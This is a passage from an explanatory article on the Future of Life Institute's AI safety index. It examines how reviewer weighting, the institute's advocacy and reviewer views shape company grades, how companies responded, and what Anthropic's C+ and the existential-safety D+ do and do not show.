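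A company's grade can depend as much on the weights each reviewer chooses as on the reviewer's opinion of the evidence. Suppose two reviewers agree that a company deserves a B for technical safety research and an F for the other three existential safety indicators. The company would get 0.75 (a D−) from a reviewer who weights the four equally and 2.1 (a C) from one who gives research 70% of the weight.

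A single grade for a whole domain can also hide important changes within it. In July 2026 one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−. The panel may have thought that more detailed risk definitions and outside reviews made up for the weaker pledge. In December 2025 the institute criticised Anthropic for not including a human uplift trial in its latest risk assessment, but the company's risk assessment grade rose from C+ to B in that edition.

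The institute admits that letting experts choose their own weights conflicts with keeping grades consistent. Fixed weights would make grades more consistent, but experts may be right that one serious weakness matters more than several minor strengths. The institute could let experts keep choosing their weights and also publish the highest and lowest grade each company received in each domain, without naming the experts who gave them.

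### An index from a campaigning organisation

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and doesn't claim to be a neutral observer of the industry. One indicator in its index is whether companies have endorsed its October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Its president, Max Tegmark, said of the first edition that the purpose was "not to shame anybody", but reputational pressure presumably works partly by embarrassing companies with low grades.

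Some reviewers hold strong public views too. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. On its July 2026 results page, the Future of Life Institute quotes another reviewer, David Krueger, calling companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Such views aren't a conflict of interest, and Krueger may have formed his by studying the evidence. But a panel with more people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe would probably have graded existential safety differently.

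This kind of bias should affect the grades more than the ranking. If every reviewer were a third of a letter too harsh on every company, most companies would get lower grades but their order would hardly change. The ranking could be biased where companies get credit for agreeing with the institute's politics. Only companies that advocate stronger safety standards can get an A for information sharing, and Anthropic, which supported California's and Illinois's safety bills, had the highest grade in that domain. Someone who thinks those laws are badly designed wouldn't count that support in Anthropic's favour.

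Signing the superintelligence statement had little effect on a company's grade for information sharing. Of the nine companies' leaders, only Z.ai's chief executive signed it, and Z.ai still got only a D.

The graded companies have said little publicly about the method. When a news agency asked xAI about the December 2025 results, the company replied "Legacy media lies", apparently through an automated system. Five companies answered the latest survey, which suggests that they think the index is worth influencing, though they may not accept its grades.

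Mistral disagrees most clearly with the index's assumptions. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme AI risks "distraction tactics" and says he doesn't believe in artificial general intelligence. From that point of view, an F for having no plan to control such a system makes little sense. The institute partly addressed this objection in its December 2025 recommendations, which allow a company either to present a credible plan or to make clear that it doesn't intend to build such systems.

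The index's pressure may have had some effect. In July 2025 the institute advised Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy, and by February 2026 Anthropic had a public policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework. Its governance grade rose from B− to B in the next edition. California's new law also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, so the index may not have been the main reason for Anthropic's policy.

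In most of its recommendations, the institute asks companies to publish, clarify or commit to something, but a few concern resources. In July 2025 it told OpenAI to rebuild its "lost safety team capacity" and Meta to invest significantly more in technical safety research, and in July 2026 it told xAI to build a substantial safety team. It didn't say how many people or how much money would be enough.

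### What a C+ means

News coverage can make the grades sound more specific than they are. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) called the whole scorecard "an existential safety index" in its headline, although existential safety is only one of the scorecard's six domains. That domain supplied roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total score in July 2026. eWEEK cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

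Anthropic's C+ is fairly good evidence that its published safety practices are better than most of its competitors'. Anthropic has come first in all four editions, with different indicators and panels. Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta is too large to be explained by one or two harsh reviewers, but the difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful.

The C+ is very weak evidence about the balance between safety and capabilities. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's score stayed between 2.64 and 2.67, while Epoch AI's figures suggest that the company's compute spending grew about fourfold a year. The index has no indicator that would show whether safety research's share of that spending rose or fell. The score also excludes everything after 3 June, including the training pauses in August and the 6% compute figure that Anthropic published in September.

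The D+ for existential safety is more relevant than the overall grade, because reviewers judged the companies' plans against the very powerful systems they are trying to build. If the reviewers are right, even the best-prepared companies are developing capabilities faster than ways to control them. The grade doesn't measure how hard any company is trying, since a lab could spend heavily on alignment and still get a D because nobody has solved the problem.
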